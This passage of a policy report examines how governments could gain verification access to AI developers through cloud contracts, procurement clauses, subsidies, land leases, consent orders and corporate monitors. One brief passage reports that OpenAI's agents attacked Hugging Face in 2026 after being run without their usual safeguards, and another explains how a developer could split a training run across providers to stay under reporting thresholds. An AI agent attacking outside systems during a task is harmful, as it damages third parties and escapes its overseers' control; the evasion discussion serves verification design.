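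The provider can still count chips and measure power, so it can calculate an upper limit on computation. But it can no longer check a suspicious job by reading the code. This would matter less to Microsoft, which declined to read content anyway, than to a provider whose contract allowed inspection.

Confidential computing can also help a customer that wants to cooperate. The chip can produce a signed statement, called an attestation, that identifies the software it has loaded. A verifier could approve a program that counts training operations, then use the attestation to confirm that the customer is running that program, while the customer's data stays secret. The provider could require this attestation as a condition of renting very large clusters.

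### Knowing who the customer is

Counting a customer's chips is of little use if the customer can rent them under several names. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and collect their names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses. Providers would also have had to report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

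The proposal rested on two executive orders. The AI reporting duty came from President Biden's order of October 2023, which set an initial threshold of 10²⁶ operations for such models. President Trump revoked that order on his return to office, before the department had issued a final rule. The older order, which Trump signed at the end of his first term, was about identifying foreign customers and did not mention training runs.

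Even a final rule would not have covered American customers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Export controls now serve part of the rule's purpose. The American licence rule of November 2026 on renting chips to Chinese companies gives overseas data centres a strong reason to find out where their large customers are headquartered, but it does not require them to find out what those customers are training.

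### Developers outside the terms

Cloud terms of service do not apply to a developer that trains on its own machines. Google and Meta own much of their computing capacity, and no outside provider has to approve what they run on it. OpenAI and Anthropic would be easier to monitor because they rent nearly all of theirs. A scheme that covered them but not Google would give them a fair complaint and a new reason to build their own data centres.

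Google, Microsoft and Amazon also compete with some of their customers, because they develop AI models and rent chips to rival developers. These developers might reasonably fear that a provider would use a monitoring clause to learn how they train their models. A provider may also want to protect a customer it has invested in, as Amazon and Google have in Anthropic and Microsoft has in OpenAI. The provider would lose rental income and share value by reporting that customer. An independent verifier could reduce both problems by receiving the measurements directly, but the provider would still control the equipment that takes them.

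A customer can also divide its work among providers. If a developer rents 1,000 H100s from each of ten providers for 30 days, each provider can truthfully report that its chips did not reach 10²⁵ operations. Together, the chips could perform five times that many. Training one model across distant sites is slower and more difficult, although developers have found ways to reduce the traffic between sites. The developer could also train in stages, moving the unfinished model from one provider to the next. To calculate the total, someone would need reports from all ten providers and would need to know that the accounts belonged to one customer.

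Large customers often negotiate their own agreements instead of accepting the standard terms. Google's cloud terms do not apply to a customer that has signed a separate "offline" agreement for the same account (Google, 2026). OpenAI's negotiated contract with CoreWeave bars the provider from looking at OpenAI's data in most circumstances. According to a report in the Israeli newspaper Globes, cited by The Decoder, Microsoft is more exposed than Amazon and Google because it never signed a dedicated contract with the Israeli government.

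A monitoring clause in the standard terms would bind mostly small customers, who could not afford a forbidden training run. A provider that required the clause of every customer would risk losing its largest accounts to a competitor that did not require it. The few companies that rent out enough chips for such a run could all agree to require the clause, but competition authorities might object, and a developer could still buy its own chips.

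## Access in exchange for government contracts, subsidies and public computing

Governments also buy AI systems, subsidise chip factories, lease land for data centres and provide time on public supercomputers, and they can make any of these conditional on access. As with chip exports, the strength of these conditions depends on how much the company needs what the government offers.

### The standard audit clause

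Most US federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation. Its clause 52.215-2, *Audit and Records-Negotiation* (2020), lets officials examine a contractor's records, though what they may examine depends on the contract. Agencies put the clause in negotiated contracts above a threshold, which rose to $350,000 in October 2025, but exempt many purchases of commercial products and services.

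| Who | What they may examine | In which contracts |
|---|---|---|
| The agency's contracting officer | Records that show costs, and the plant where the work takes place | Those where the price depends on costs or hours worked |
| The agency's contracting officer | All records related to the proposal, the negotiations, the pricing and the work itself | Those where the contractor had to certify its cost or pricing data |
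| The agency's contracting officer | Records behind the contractor's reports on cost, funding or performance | Those that require such reports |
| The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, GAO | Directly pertinent records of transactions, and current employees by interview | All that carry the standard clause |

These rights last until three years after the final payment, or longer if there is a lawsuit. The contractor must copy the clause into subcontracts above the threshold if they are priced by cost or hours, or if they require certified pricing data or reports. The clause would not usually apply to a cloud company that rents chips to the contractor at a fixed commercial price.

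The audit clause sets no penalty for refusal, but the agency can withhold payment or terminate the contract. The Comptroller General and the Defense Department's auditors can also issue subpoenas, which courts enforce. A company can decline the contract, but once it signs, the government has something close to compelled access to the records the clause covers.

Lying to the auditors is riskier than refusing them. Under the False Claims Act, a company that uses a false record to get paid can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. Anyone who knowingly makes a false statement to a federal agency can also go to prison for up to five years. A whistleblower can sue under the False Claims Act on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered, typically between 15% and 30%. This lets someone who didn't sign the contract sue over false records, which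 most inspection clauses between companies don't allow. But the Act only applies if the lie is connected to a claim for government money.

### Could the clause reach a training run?

The clause defines records to include computer data of any type, so a training log would qualify. But officials may examine records only for particular purposes, nearly all related to what the government pays. If an agency reimbursed a developer for the cost of a training run, the chips' activity logs would be evidence of that cost, and auditors could visit the data centre. The auditors would have no right to the logs for the developer's next commercial model, however large it was.

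AI companies also tend to sell under contracts without the clause. For many commercial purchases, a shorter FAR clause gives access only to the Comptroller General, and only to records of transactions under the contract. Some agencies add their own terms, as the State Department does under *Examination of records*, part of its purchasing rules (DOSAR). The Defense Department's July 2025 agreement with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million, was an "other transaction", a type of agreement for prototypes that falls outside the FAR.

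A clause meant for verification would have to cover all of a company's large training runs, whoever paid for them. It would also have to require the company to keep logs, because under the present clause the Comptroller General cannot demand records that the company would not otherwise have. It would need tighter limits on copying too. Auditors may currently copy the records they examine, which is harmless for invoices, but no developer would let them copy model weights. Inspectors could instead read the weights on the company's premises, as IAEA inspectors sometimes read sensitive designs at American nuclear plants.

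Officials can audit the records behind a performance report, so an agency might get access to training logs by requiring a quarterly report on every training run above 10²⁴ operations. The company would probably object that runs unrelated to the contract have nothing to do with its performance. The agency would do better to state the disclosure duty explicitly than to rely on a clever reading of an accounting clause.

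In 2009 the government widened the clause for contracts paid for with economic stimulus money. The new version also gave inspectors general access and extended the examination of records to all subcontracts. This suggests officials can ask for more when they are handing out new money, though the 2009 version was still about transactions.

The published regulation still contained the standard wording in March 2026. However, the Department of Commerce (2025) describes a wider overhaul of the FAR in which agencies adopt replacement text before the formal rules change, so a particular contract may use different wording.

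### New clauses for buying AI

In April 2025 the White House budget office encouraged federal agencies to test AI products themselves and to keep monitoring them after purchase. In July President Trump ordered agencies to buy only large language models that met two "unbiased AI principles", on truthfulness and ideological neutrality. His order told the budget office to accept documents such as a model's system prompt or evaluations as evidence of compliance, and to avoid requiring companies to disclose model weights where practicable.

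The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, then drafted a standard contract clause. The first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have applied to purchases of AI capabilities generally. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) notes that the draft would have overridden a seller's commercial terms on AI, including terms the government had already accepted.

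GSA published a narrower draft in June, covering contracts where a large language model processes government data. Its duties would have passed down the whole supply chain, reaching developers with no government contract, according to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026). In August, companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still objected to the unbiased AI principles and the possible exclusion of open-source models, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026).

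According to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026), the final clause took effect on 19 October with some of the changes industry groups had requested. GSA adopted it as a "deviation", which agencies can use before a formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that this rulemaking is still to come. GSA also planned to add the clause in November to its Multiple Award Schedule, the catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts from which many agencies buy.

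The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) summarizes the clause's main terms. A contractor must report a material violation within 72 hours. It must also pass the clause on to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy or operate the model, which addresses the gap between a chipmaker's sale contract and a developer's lease. The clause overrides conflicting terms of service. But the contractor demonstrates compliance mainly through documents, including statements from its subcontractors. The clause exists to protect government data, and it doesn't apply when a contractor uses a language model only in its own internal systems.

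When a supplier plans to change a model, the clause gives the government notice, access to the successor and a chance to run its own tests, according to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026). Zava recommends that private buyers ask for the same but warns that they lack GSA's bargaining power.

This right is useful because the agency does not have to accept the developer's word that a new model behaves like the old one, and it can refuse a model that fails its tests. But these tests, like CAISI's, cover only the models that a company hands over.

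### The Defense Department's demand

The best-known fight over the terms of an AI purchase was about usage restrictions, not inspections. In 2026 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used its position as a customer to try to remove two that Anthropic had placed on its models.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, under a usage policy that banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the policy and could not see what the military typed into the models, so it also depended on a contractual promise it couldn't verify.

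The department had more access to Claude than Anthropic had to the department's use of it. Before each new Claude model went into operation, the department and outside cloud providers ran their own security tests and evaluations without Anthropic's supervision. A large customer can evidently get pre-deployment access as an ordinary part of buying a model.

In the autumn of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance when they wrote existing law. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services.

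Hegseth met Anthropic's Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He threatened to designate it a supply chain risk if it did not, and to cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supplies for national defence, to compel Anthropic to provide its services without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

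### What the government did next

On 27 February, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as Defense six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any commercial business with Anthropic. In early March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and his department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

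The government did not behave as though it thought Anthropic was dangerous. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth's determination, the under secretary negotiating with Amodei emailed him that the two sides were "very close". By April, officials were discussing with Anthropic how agencies could use its new model, Mythos. The department also had other suppliers, including OpenAI, which announced a deal with it at about the time the talks with Anthropic collapsed.

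Anthropic sued in two courts because the two laws have different procedures for challenges. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it in public and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. The first law covers adversaries who might sabotage military systems, and she held that Anthropic did not fit its definition. She also held that Hegseth had no authority to stop defence contractors from doing unrelated business with the company, but confirmed that the department could choose another supplier.

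The government had already retreated from some of its broadest claims. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* lists Justice Department statements that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Department of War.

The appeals court in Washington, D.C., took a different view of the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and upheld the department's decision on 25 September by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude's continued use in its systems as a national security risk. The judges considered it the secretary's job to balance the risks of a new technology, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States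 Department of War*.

Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the panel delayed the effect of its ruling. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. If the panel's ruling stands, the department can keep Claude out of its own supply chain, but Judge Lin's ruling still stops the wider boycott.

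### Why a buyer's leverage is a poor foundation

The department had a reasonable concern. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the military faces uncertainty when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product. A commander would not want to discover during an operation that the contract forbids it. That is a good reason to buy from someone else, but a much weaker reason to discourage other companies from dealing with the supplier.

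Anthropic's refusal also shows that a government contract may matter little to a leading developer. The company was prepared to lose an agreement worth at most $200 million over two years. By contrast, it estimated that the government's wider measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The more damaging pressure came from powers that ordinary customers do not have, and Judge Lin found most of it unlawful.

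A government that wanted inspections could make the same kinds of threat. It would have a strong legal basis for refusing to buy from a developer that kept inspectors out, but losing those sales might not be enough to change the developer's mind. A broader boycott would be a stronger threat but more likely to fail in court. The appeals court has left room for measures between these two, at least where the government can describe a product as a security risk to its own systems. Anthropic warns that this would expose companies to punishment for refusing the department's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

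The government could also use the same leverage against a verifier. A developer might promise an international body that it would restrict certain uses of its models, and the government, as its largest customer, might then demand that it drop the restriction. In this case the government wanted fewer limits, but a different administration could want more, and the other parties to an AI agreement would have no say in that decision.

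Competition among suppliers helps a buyer such as the department, which needed only one good company to accept its terms. It doesn't help verify an agreement to limit AI development, because every leading developer has to admit inspectors, including those that have no interest in government work.

### Subsidies for chip factories

Subsidies can be larger, and their conditions can cover more of a company's business. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion to subsidize chipmaking in the United States. A recipient must agree not to significantly expand chip production in China and certain other countries for ten years, with exceptions for older types of chip. It must also notify the Commerce Department of planned expansions there and supply the records the department requests to check compliance. If it breaks the agreement, the department can recover the whole award.

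The government pays for a factory in Arizona or Ohio, but the condition applies to what the company does in China, so it is closer to verification than the FAR audit clause is. A subsidy for data centres could similarly require a company to report all its large training runs, including those on other sites.

The department also required companies that received more than $150 million to share part of any unexpectedly high returns, up to 75% of the award, so it needed to see how the projects were performing. It paid in stages as companies reached agreed milestones. This gives a funder more leverage than paying at the start, because withholding the next instalment is much easier than suing to recover money already paid.

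Even so, the government can give up these rights. Intel won an award of up to $7.86 billion in November 2024 and had received $2.2 billion by August 2025. That month, the Trump administration converted its remaining support into a stake of about 10%, which made the government one of Intel's largest shareholders. Intel announced that the government would drop the repayment and profit-sharing terms on the money already paid. The government also agreed to take no board seat and no special rights to information.

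The main recipients make chips and do not train leading AI models, so access to their records would help with a different part of verification, which is accounting for chips. A chipmaker has records of how many AI chips it has made and which customers ordered them. An inspector could compare those figures with the chips that data centres declare and look for discrepancies. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, would be the most useful source. But its American award of $6.6 billion was only about a tenth of the $65 billion it then planned to invest in Arizona, and most of its production was in Taiwan. It could probably have turned down the award rather than accept a condition that its customers strongly opposed.

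### Data centres on federal land

On 14 January 2025, six days before leaving office, President Biden ordered the Defense and Energy departments to find federal sites where companies could build data centres for advanced AI. The companies would pay the full cost. In return for a lease and help with permits, they would have to meet security standards, including for protecting model weights, and cooperate with government evaluation of the national security risks of models developed there.

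Of all the benefits the US government has offered, leasing federal land for data centres best matched an AI verifier's needs. The government would have been the landlord of a site where a company trained its most advanced models, and could have written access into the lease before construction began. Leaving would have been expensive for a developer with a half-finished data centre.

President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025, before anyone could find out whether its conditions worked. He replaced it with one that aimed to speed up permits for large data centres and also offered federal land, but had no equivalent requirement to evaluate models. On 24 July the Energy Department named four sites for AI data centres: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River. Ordinary safety and environmental rules still apply there. The department could add evaluation terms to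 a lease, but the president no longer requires it to.

A signed lease would have been harder to undo than an executive order, because one party can end or change a lease only if the other agrees or the lease allows it. Biden's schedule left no time to sign any leases before the change of administration.

### Public supercomputers

Governments have the most control over computers they fund themselves. In January 2024, the US National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives American researchers and teachers access to computing, data and models. Britain's AI Research Resource includes Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly as powerful as an H100. The EU offers time on its EuroHPC supercomputers to academics, start-ups and smaller companies.

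Applicants to these programmes generally describe their project, agree to use the computer for that purpose and report on the results. The operator can suspend the accounts of users who break the rules. Its own logs record how long each job ran and on how many chips, so it doesn't need a private data centre's permission to see this. If governments wanted to check every large job on these machines, they could do so by changing the terms of use.

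The allocations are small by the standards of leading developers. EuroHPC's "fast lane" for companies offers up to 50,000 chip-hours. On H100s running constantly at top speed, that would be about 3.6 × 10²³ operations, roughly a third of the lowest training ceiling in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. EuroHPC grants larger allocations after a fuller review.

The whole of Isambard-AI could perform 10²⁴ operations in a little over a day at top speed, or within a week at more realistic speeds. An agreement with a low ceiling on computation would therefore have to cover public supercomputers too, and other governments might not accept the owner's word about what it runs on them.

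### Who would still accept the condition?

Most of these benefits are small compared with the leading companies' budgets. In January 2025 Microsoft said it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in that financial year, roughly twice the CHIPS manufacturing fund, which Congress had spread over five years. At that rate, Microsoft would spend more in a day than Anthropic could have earned from its two-year defence agreement. By Epoch AI's estimates, Isambard-AI has less than half a percent as many chips as OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

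| Benefit | Size | Access attached to it so far | Who might accept inspections in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence AI agreement | Up to $200 million over two years | Tests of the model on sale | Developers that depend on government customers |
| CHIPS award | Up to $7.86 billion for Intel | Records on expansion in China, financial reports | Chip makers that could not finance a factory alone |
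| Federal data centre site | A lease and help with permits | Model evaluations, until July 2025 | Developers short of land or electricity |
| Public computing | Up to 50,000 chip hours in EuroHPC's fast lane | A project plan, usage logs and a report | Universities and start-ups |

A government can offer sites with electricity as well as money. A developer with plenty of capital may still have to wait years for a grid connection, and a federal site with spare power could let it open a data centre much sooner, which might be worth more to it than any subsidy. The developer would receive this benefit only once, so the government would have to write inspection rights into the lease at the start, before the developer had its power and lost interest in cooperating.

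Government contracts can also be worth more than their revenue, because a security clearance or a large public customer reassures private buyers. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns after the government turned against it. A developer might therefore accept modest inspections to remain an approved supplier, even if it could easily replace the revenue. But it would weigh that advantage against the risk of exposing its training methods, and Anthropic endured far worse than a lost contract to keep two usage restrictions.

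Universities and start-ups would accept much more demanding terms, because they have few other ways to get this much computing. But they are also the least likely to exceed a high training ceiling, so the offer would have the usual problem of adverse selection. Public supercomputers could still host the pilot projects that Baker and colleagues recommend. A government could test a chip-logging system on its own machine without first persuading a private company to install it.

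## Consent orders and corporate monitors

Enforcement authorities can also get access to a company by settling a case against it. Such a case can begin when a company breaks a voluntary public promise and an authority accuses it of deception. The company settles by accepting a consent order, which an agency or a court can enforce. The order may require an outsider to check the company for years. This person is called a monitor in criminal settlements and usually an assessor in privacy settlements.

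### When a broken promise counts as deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considers a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead. If an AI company advertises that an outside laboratory tests every model before release, then skips the test for one model, the FTC could sue over the false advertisement even though no law required the test.

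In 2012 a member of the public asked the FTC to fine Facebook for deceiving its users. The FTC (2012) replied that it could not seek civil penalties for a violation of Section 5 of the FTC Act itself, but could seek them if Facebook violated the resulting order. Those penalties now exceed $50,000 per violation, and each day of noncompliance can count as a separate violation.

States have their own laws against deceptive business practices, and many let the attorney general seek penalties for a first offence. In a case against OpenAI, the Florida Attorney General is asking for up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. The FTC and most attorneys general can also demand documents while they investigate, which is a form of compelled access.

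Deception law punishes false statements, so it does little about a company that openly refuses to cooperate. A developer deceives nobody by announcing that it will stop outside testing, or by promising to test "where appropriate". A promise is also hard to enforce if the company meant it at the time, unless the company kept repeating it after it had stopped being true. A private assurance to a government tester probably misleads no customers. The law therefore gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague, as most of the signatories' promises in the White House Accord are.

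### The first order against Facebook

In December 2009 Facebook changed its website and made public some information that users had chosen to keep private. The FTC accused it of deception, and the two sides settled. According to the FTC (2012), the final order of August 2012 required Facebook to get users' express consent before sharing information beyond their privacy settings and to maintain a comprehensive privacy programme. An independent professional would assess that programme every two years for 20 years.

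Facebook chose the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), and the FTC had to approve the choice. PwC's report for February 2015 to February 2017 concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working well enough to give reasonable assurance that users' information was protected.

During those two years, in December 2015, Facebook learned from a newspaper that a researcher had passed its users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. About 270,000 people had installed the researcher's app, which also collected data about their friends, up to 87 million people in all. Most of the public learned about it from the press in March 2018.

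PwC may have missed the problem partly because Facebook's rules had allowed apps to collect data about users' friends. An assessor who checks only whether controls work as the company describes them can miss that a control is too weak. An AI auditor could make the same mistake by confirming that a developer follows its safety policy without checking whether the policy is adequate.

### Five billion dollars and a stronger assessor

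On 24 July 2019 the government sued Facebook for breaking the 2012 order. The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* lists three alleged breaches: misrepresenting how far users could control their data, misrepresenting what Facebook let third parties see, and failing to maintain a reasonable privacy programme.

Facebook settled for $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue. The FTC could not have fined it for the original deception, so the 2012 order made the penalty possible. In return, the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) settled all claims that the company, its officers and its directors had broken the 2012 order before 12 June 2019.

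The new terms addressed the weakness in PwC's work. The assessor must now gather its own facts and take its own samples, and may not rely mainly on what managers say (FTC 2019). Facebook still picks the assessor, but the FTC approves the choice and can remove the assessor. According to JD Supra, Facebook may not mislead the assessor, and managers may not attend the assessor's meetings with the board's new privacy committee.

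Mark Zuckerberg must also certify to the FTC every quarter that the privacy programme complies with the order. If a certificate is false, the FTC can seek civil penalties against him personally, and he could face criminal charges. None of the voluntary AI arrangements is known to make a chief executive personally liable in this way. A company's certificate that it had declared all its large training runs would be more credible if its chief executive could go to prison for lying in it.

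### The attempt to tighten the order again

The stronger assessor seems to have been more useful. In May 2023 the FTC said the assessor had found gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme of the company, by then called Meta. The FTC also accused Meta of breaking the order again and of misleading parents about a messaging app for children.

The FTC proposed to stop Meta from making money from the data of people under 18. Meta would also have needed the assessor's written confirmation that its privacy programme fully complied before launching a new product. A similar condition on an AI developer would remove the incentive to rush the outside check, because the launch would have to wait for it.

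Meta argued that the FTC could not rewrite the 2019 settlement on its own. The US Department of Justice's *Plaintiff's Consent Motion for Entry of Stipulated Order* had asked a federal court to approve the penalty, but the FTC put the detailed rules on Facebook's conduct in its own amended order. In November 2023 the judge who had approved the settlement held that he had no power to stop the FTC from changing that order. Meta appealed and filed a second case challenging the FTC's structure as unconstitutional.

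The FTC's docket, *Facebook, Inc., In the Matter of* (2025), lists a decision on the FTC's authority to modify the order. So in January 2025, 20 months after proposing the changes, the FTC was still addressing whether it could make them. An agency that wants stronger terms should get them while negotiating the settlement, because afterwards the company has a binding document to defend and can afford years of litigation.

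### Binance and its two monitors

Prosecutors have more bargaining power than the FTC because they can threaten a criminal conviction. In November 2023 the cryptocurrency exchange Binance pleaded guilty to breaking American money-laundering and sanctions laws. It agreed to pay more than $4.3 billion and to accept two monitors, one reporting to the Justice Department for three years and the other to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, for five.

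The company normally proposes candidates for monitor, and the authority chooses one. In May 2024, six months after Binance's plea, the Justice Department reportedly settled on Forensic Risk Alliance, a consulting firm, and FinCEN on the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. Binance pays for both monitors.

FinCEN's monitor gives the Treasury access to Binance's books, records and systems. This access is much wider than a privacy assessment and closer to what an AI verifier would want. FinCEN also suspended $150 million of its penalty, which Binance must pay if it breaks the terms on compliance and monitoring. This gives Binance a reason to cooperate throughout, and FinCEN does not have to prove its losses from a refusal. The agreed daily payment in the stronger inspection clause for a chip sale works in much the same way.

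The monitors report to the authorities, and the public does not see their reports. That secrecy is easier to defend than OpenAI's control over its assessors' publications, because a public authority reads the monitors' full findings. But customers and foreign governments have to trust the authority to act on those findings.

In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Binance was close to a deal with the Justice Department to end its three-year monitorship early. The next month President Trump pardoned Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao. Ending the department's monitorship would not by itself end FinCEN's. Having two authorities protects the arrangement only partly, because both answer to the same president.

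### The Justice Department's new policy

The Justice Department had already become more sceptical of monitors. In May 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then head of its Criminal Division, told prosecutors in a memorandum to impose one only when the benefits outweigh the cost and the burden on the business. Prosecutors must consider how likely the company is to commit further crimes that harm American interests, whether a regulator already oversees it, and how good its compliance programme is.

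The memorandum also caps monitors' hourly fees and requires an approved budget and at least two meetings a year among the company, the monitor and the department. Some of this is sensible, because a monitor who bills by the hour has a reason to keep finding things to examine. Companies had complained about this for years.

The Criminal Division also began reviewing existing monitorships one by one. By then Glencore, a commodity trader, had announced that the Justice Department was ending its two monitorships more than a year early. Companies tolerate monitors mainly because they cannot get rid of them, and that reason weakens if a change in policy can shorten the term.

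Under the memorandum's test, an AI developer that had committed a crime might be a better candidate for a monitor than a bank, because no federal regulator supervises AI developers day to day. But exceeding a training ceiling is not a crime in the United States, so prosecutors would need some other offense before seeking a monitor.

### What OpenAI promised two states

OpenAI began as a non-profit, and state attorneys general supervise charities. When it wanted to restructure its for-profit business in 2025, it needed the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is headquartered, not to object. Delaware's review lasted more than a year. Both states obtained undertakings without having to prove that OpenAI had broken a law, because OpenAI wanted something from them. The undertakings are therefore part settlement and part access condition.

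The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the commitments the state secured. The non-profit keeps control of the new company and can appoint and remove its directors. On safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The non-profit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow. Delaware gets advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance. The list gives no end date for the commitments and no penalty for breaking them.

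California's terms are in a signed agreement, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which gives the state more to work with:

- Senior members of the company must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and more often if needed.
- Before these meetings, OpenAI must give the office timely information about its operations and its progress towards its mission.
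- The non-profit must give at least 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a material cut in its own special voting rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California.
- The state can hire experts to review those transactions, and the non-profit must pay their reasonable costs.
- OpenAI must tell the state in advance of any material change to the safety committee's authority.

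The notice rule is well drafted. A notice that leaves out material facts does not count as filed, so OpenAI cannot start the 21-day period with a cursory letter. The state can also request further information material to its review.

None of this lets the state inspect a model, a training log or a data centre. The paid experts can review a corporate transaction, but the agreement gives them no role in testing a model before release. The state could use the duty to supply information on "operations" to ask about a training run, but OpenAI could give a short answer and claim to have complied. The safety committee will receive unredacted findings from some of the outside assessors OpenAI has chosen. The attorney general can ask about those findings at a quarterly meeting, but has no clear right to read them.

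The agreement has no expiry date and ends only if both sides consent in writing. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. OpenAI cannot withdraw on its own, as it probably could from its agreement with CAISI, and a new attorney general could neglect the agreement but could not cancel it alone. The agreement sets no fine for a breach, so the court would have to choose a remedy. California kept its other powers. The agreement does not affect either side's rights in other cases, and the state's decision not to object depends on OpenAI having told it the truth.

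Critics disagree about how much the states achieved. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed the plan, counts 20 concessions in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). It still considers the result contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission, but a substantial improvement on the first proposal. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that some critics think the deal has many gaps. A critic named Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control "is illusory", because there is no evidence that the non-profit has ever imposed its values on the business.

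Weissman's objection also matters for access, because the undertakings rely on the non-profit's board to question the company on the public's behalf. If the board asks few hard questions, the states will learn mostly about changes in ownership and very little about what the models can do.

### The states' lawsuits of 2026

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, 15 states sent OpenAI a letter demanding transparency, according to *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). In the letter, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) accused OpenAI of running an agent without its usual safeguards against hacking and failing to confirm that the test environment was isolated. A letter cannot compel an answer, but a state can then formally demand documents if its consumer protection law allows it.

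Florida had already sued OpenAI in June. One of its claims closely follows the deception route. It alleges that OpenAI's voluntary assurance that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" was false and that customers relied on it.

Eight more states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) sued OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October. They accuse it of breaking consumer protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults, according to Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026). Their complaints also cover more than chatbots, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them.

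The cases are at an early stage. Florida asks the court for damages, penalties, and orders requiring OpenAI to stop the alleged deception and to get parents' consent before collecting young children's data. It does not ask for a monitor, an auditor or access to OpenAI's systems. The eight states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). Those safeguards could include an outside monitor, particularly in a settlement.

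The lawsuits may produce some access before then. Each side in an American civil case can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath, and a judge can punish a refusal. A state could learn more about OpenAI's safety testing this way than California can under its agreement, though courts often keep such documents confidential and limit demands to the subject of the case.

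Meta's proposed settlement with 51 attorneys general suggests how the cases might end. The settlement, reached in August 2026, concerns features that allegedly drive compulsive use of Instagram and Facebook. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) says the settlement would take effect through a consent judgment once a court approved it and would require major changes to both platforms within months.

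### How far an AI verifier could rely on orders

The table compares the three arrangements by the questions that matter most to a verifier.

| | Facebook's 2019 settlement | Binance's monitors | California's agreement with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the company leave alone? | No | No | No |
| What follows a breach? | Civil penalties, and personal liability for false certificates | Further penalties, including the suspended $150 million | A lawsuit, with no set penalty |
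| Who can enforce it? | The federal government | The Justice Department and the Treasury | The state |
| What can outsiders examine? | The privacy programme | Compliance records and systems | Corporate changes, and whatever OpenAI supplies for meetings |

All three are much harder for a company to leave than the agreements that AI developers have made with CAISI or METR.

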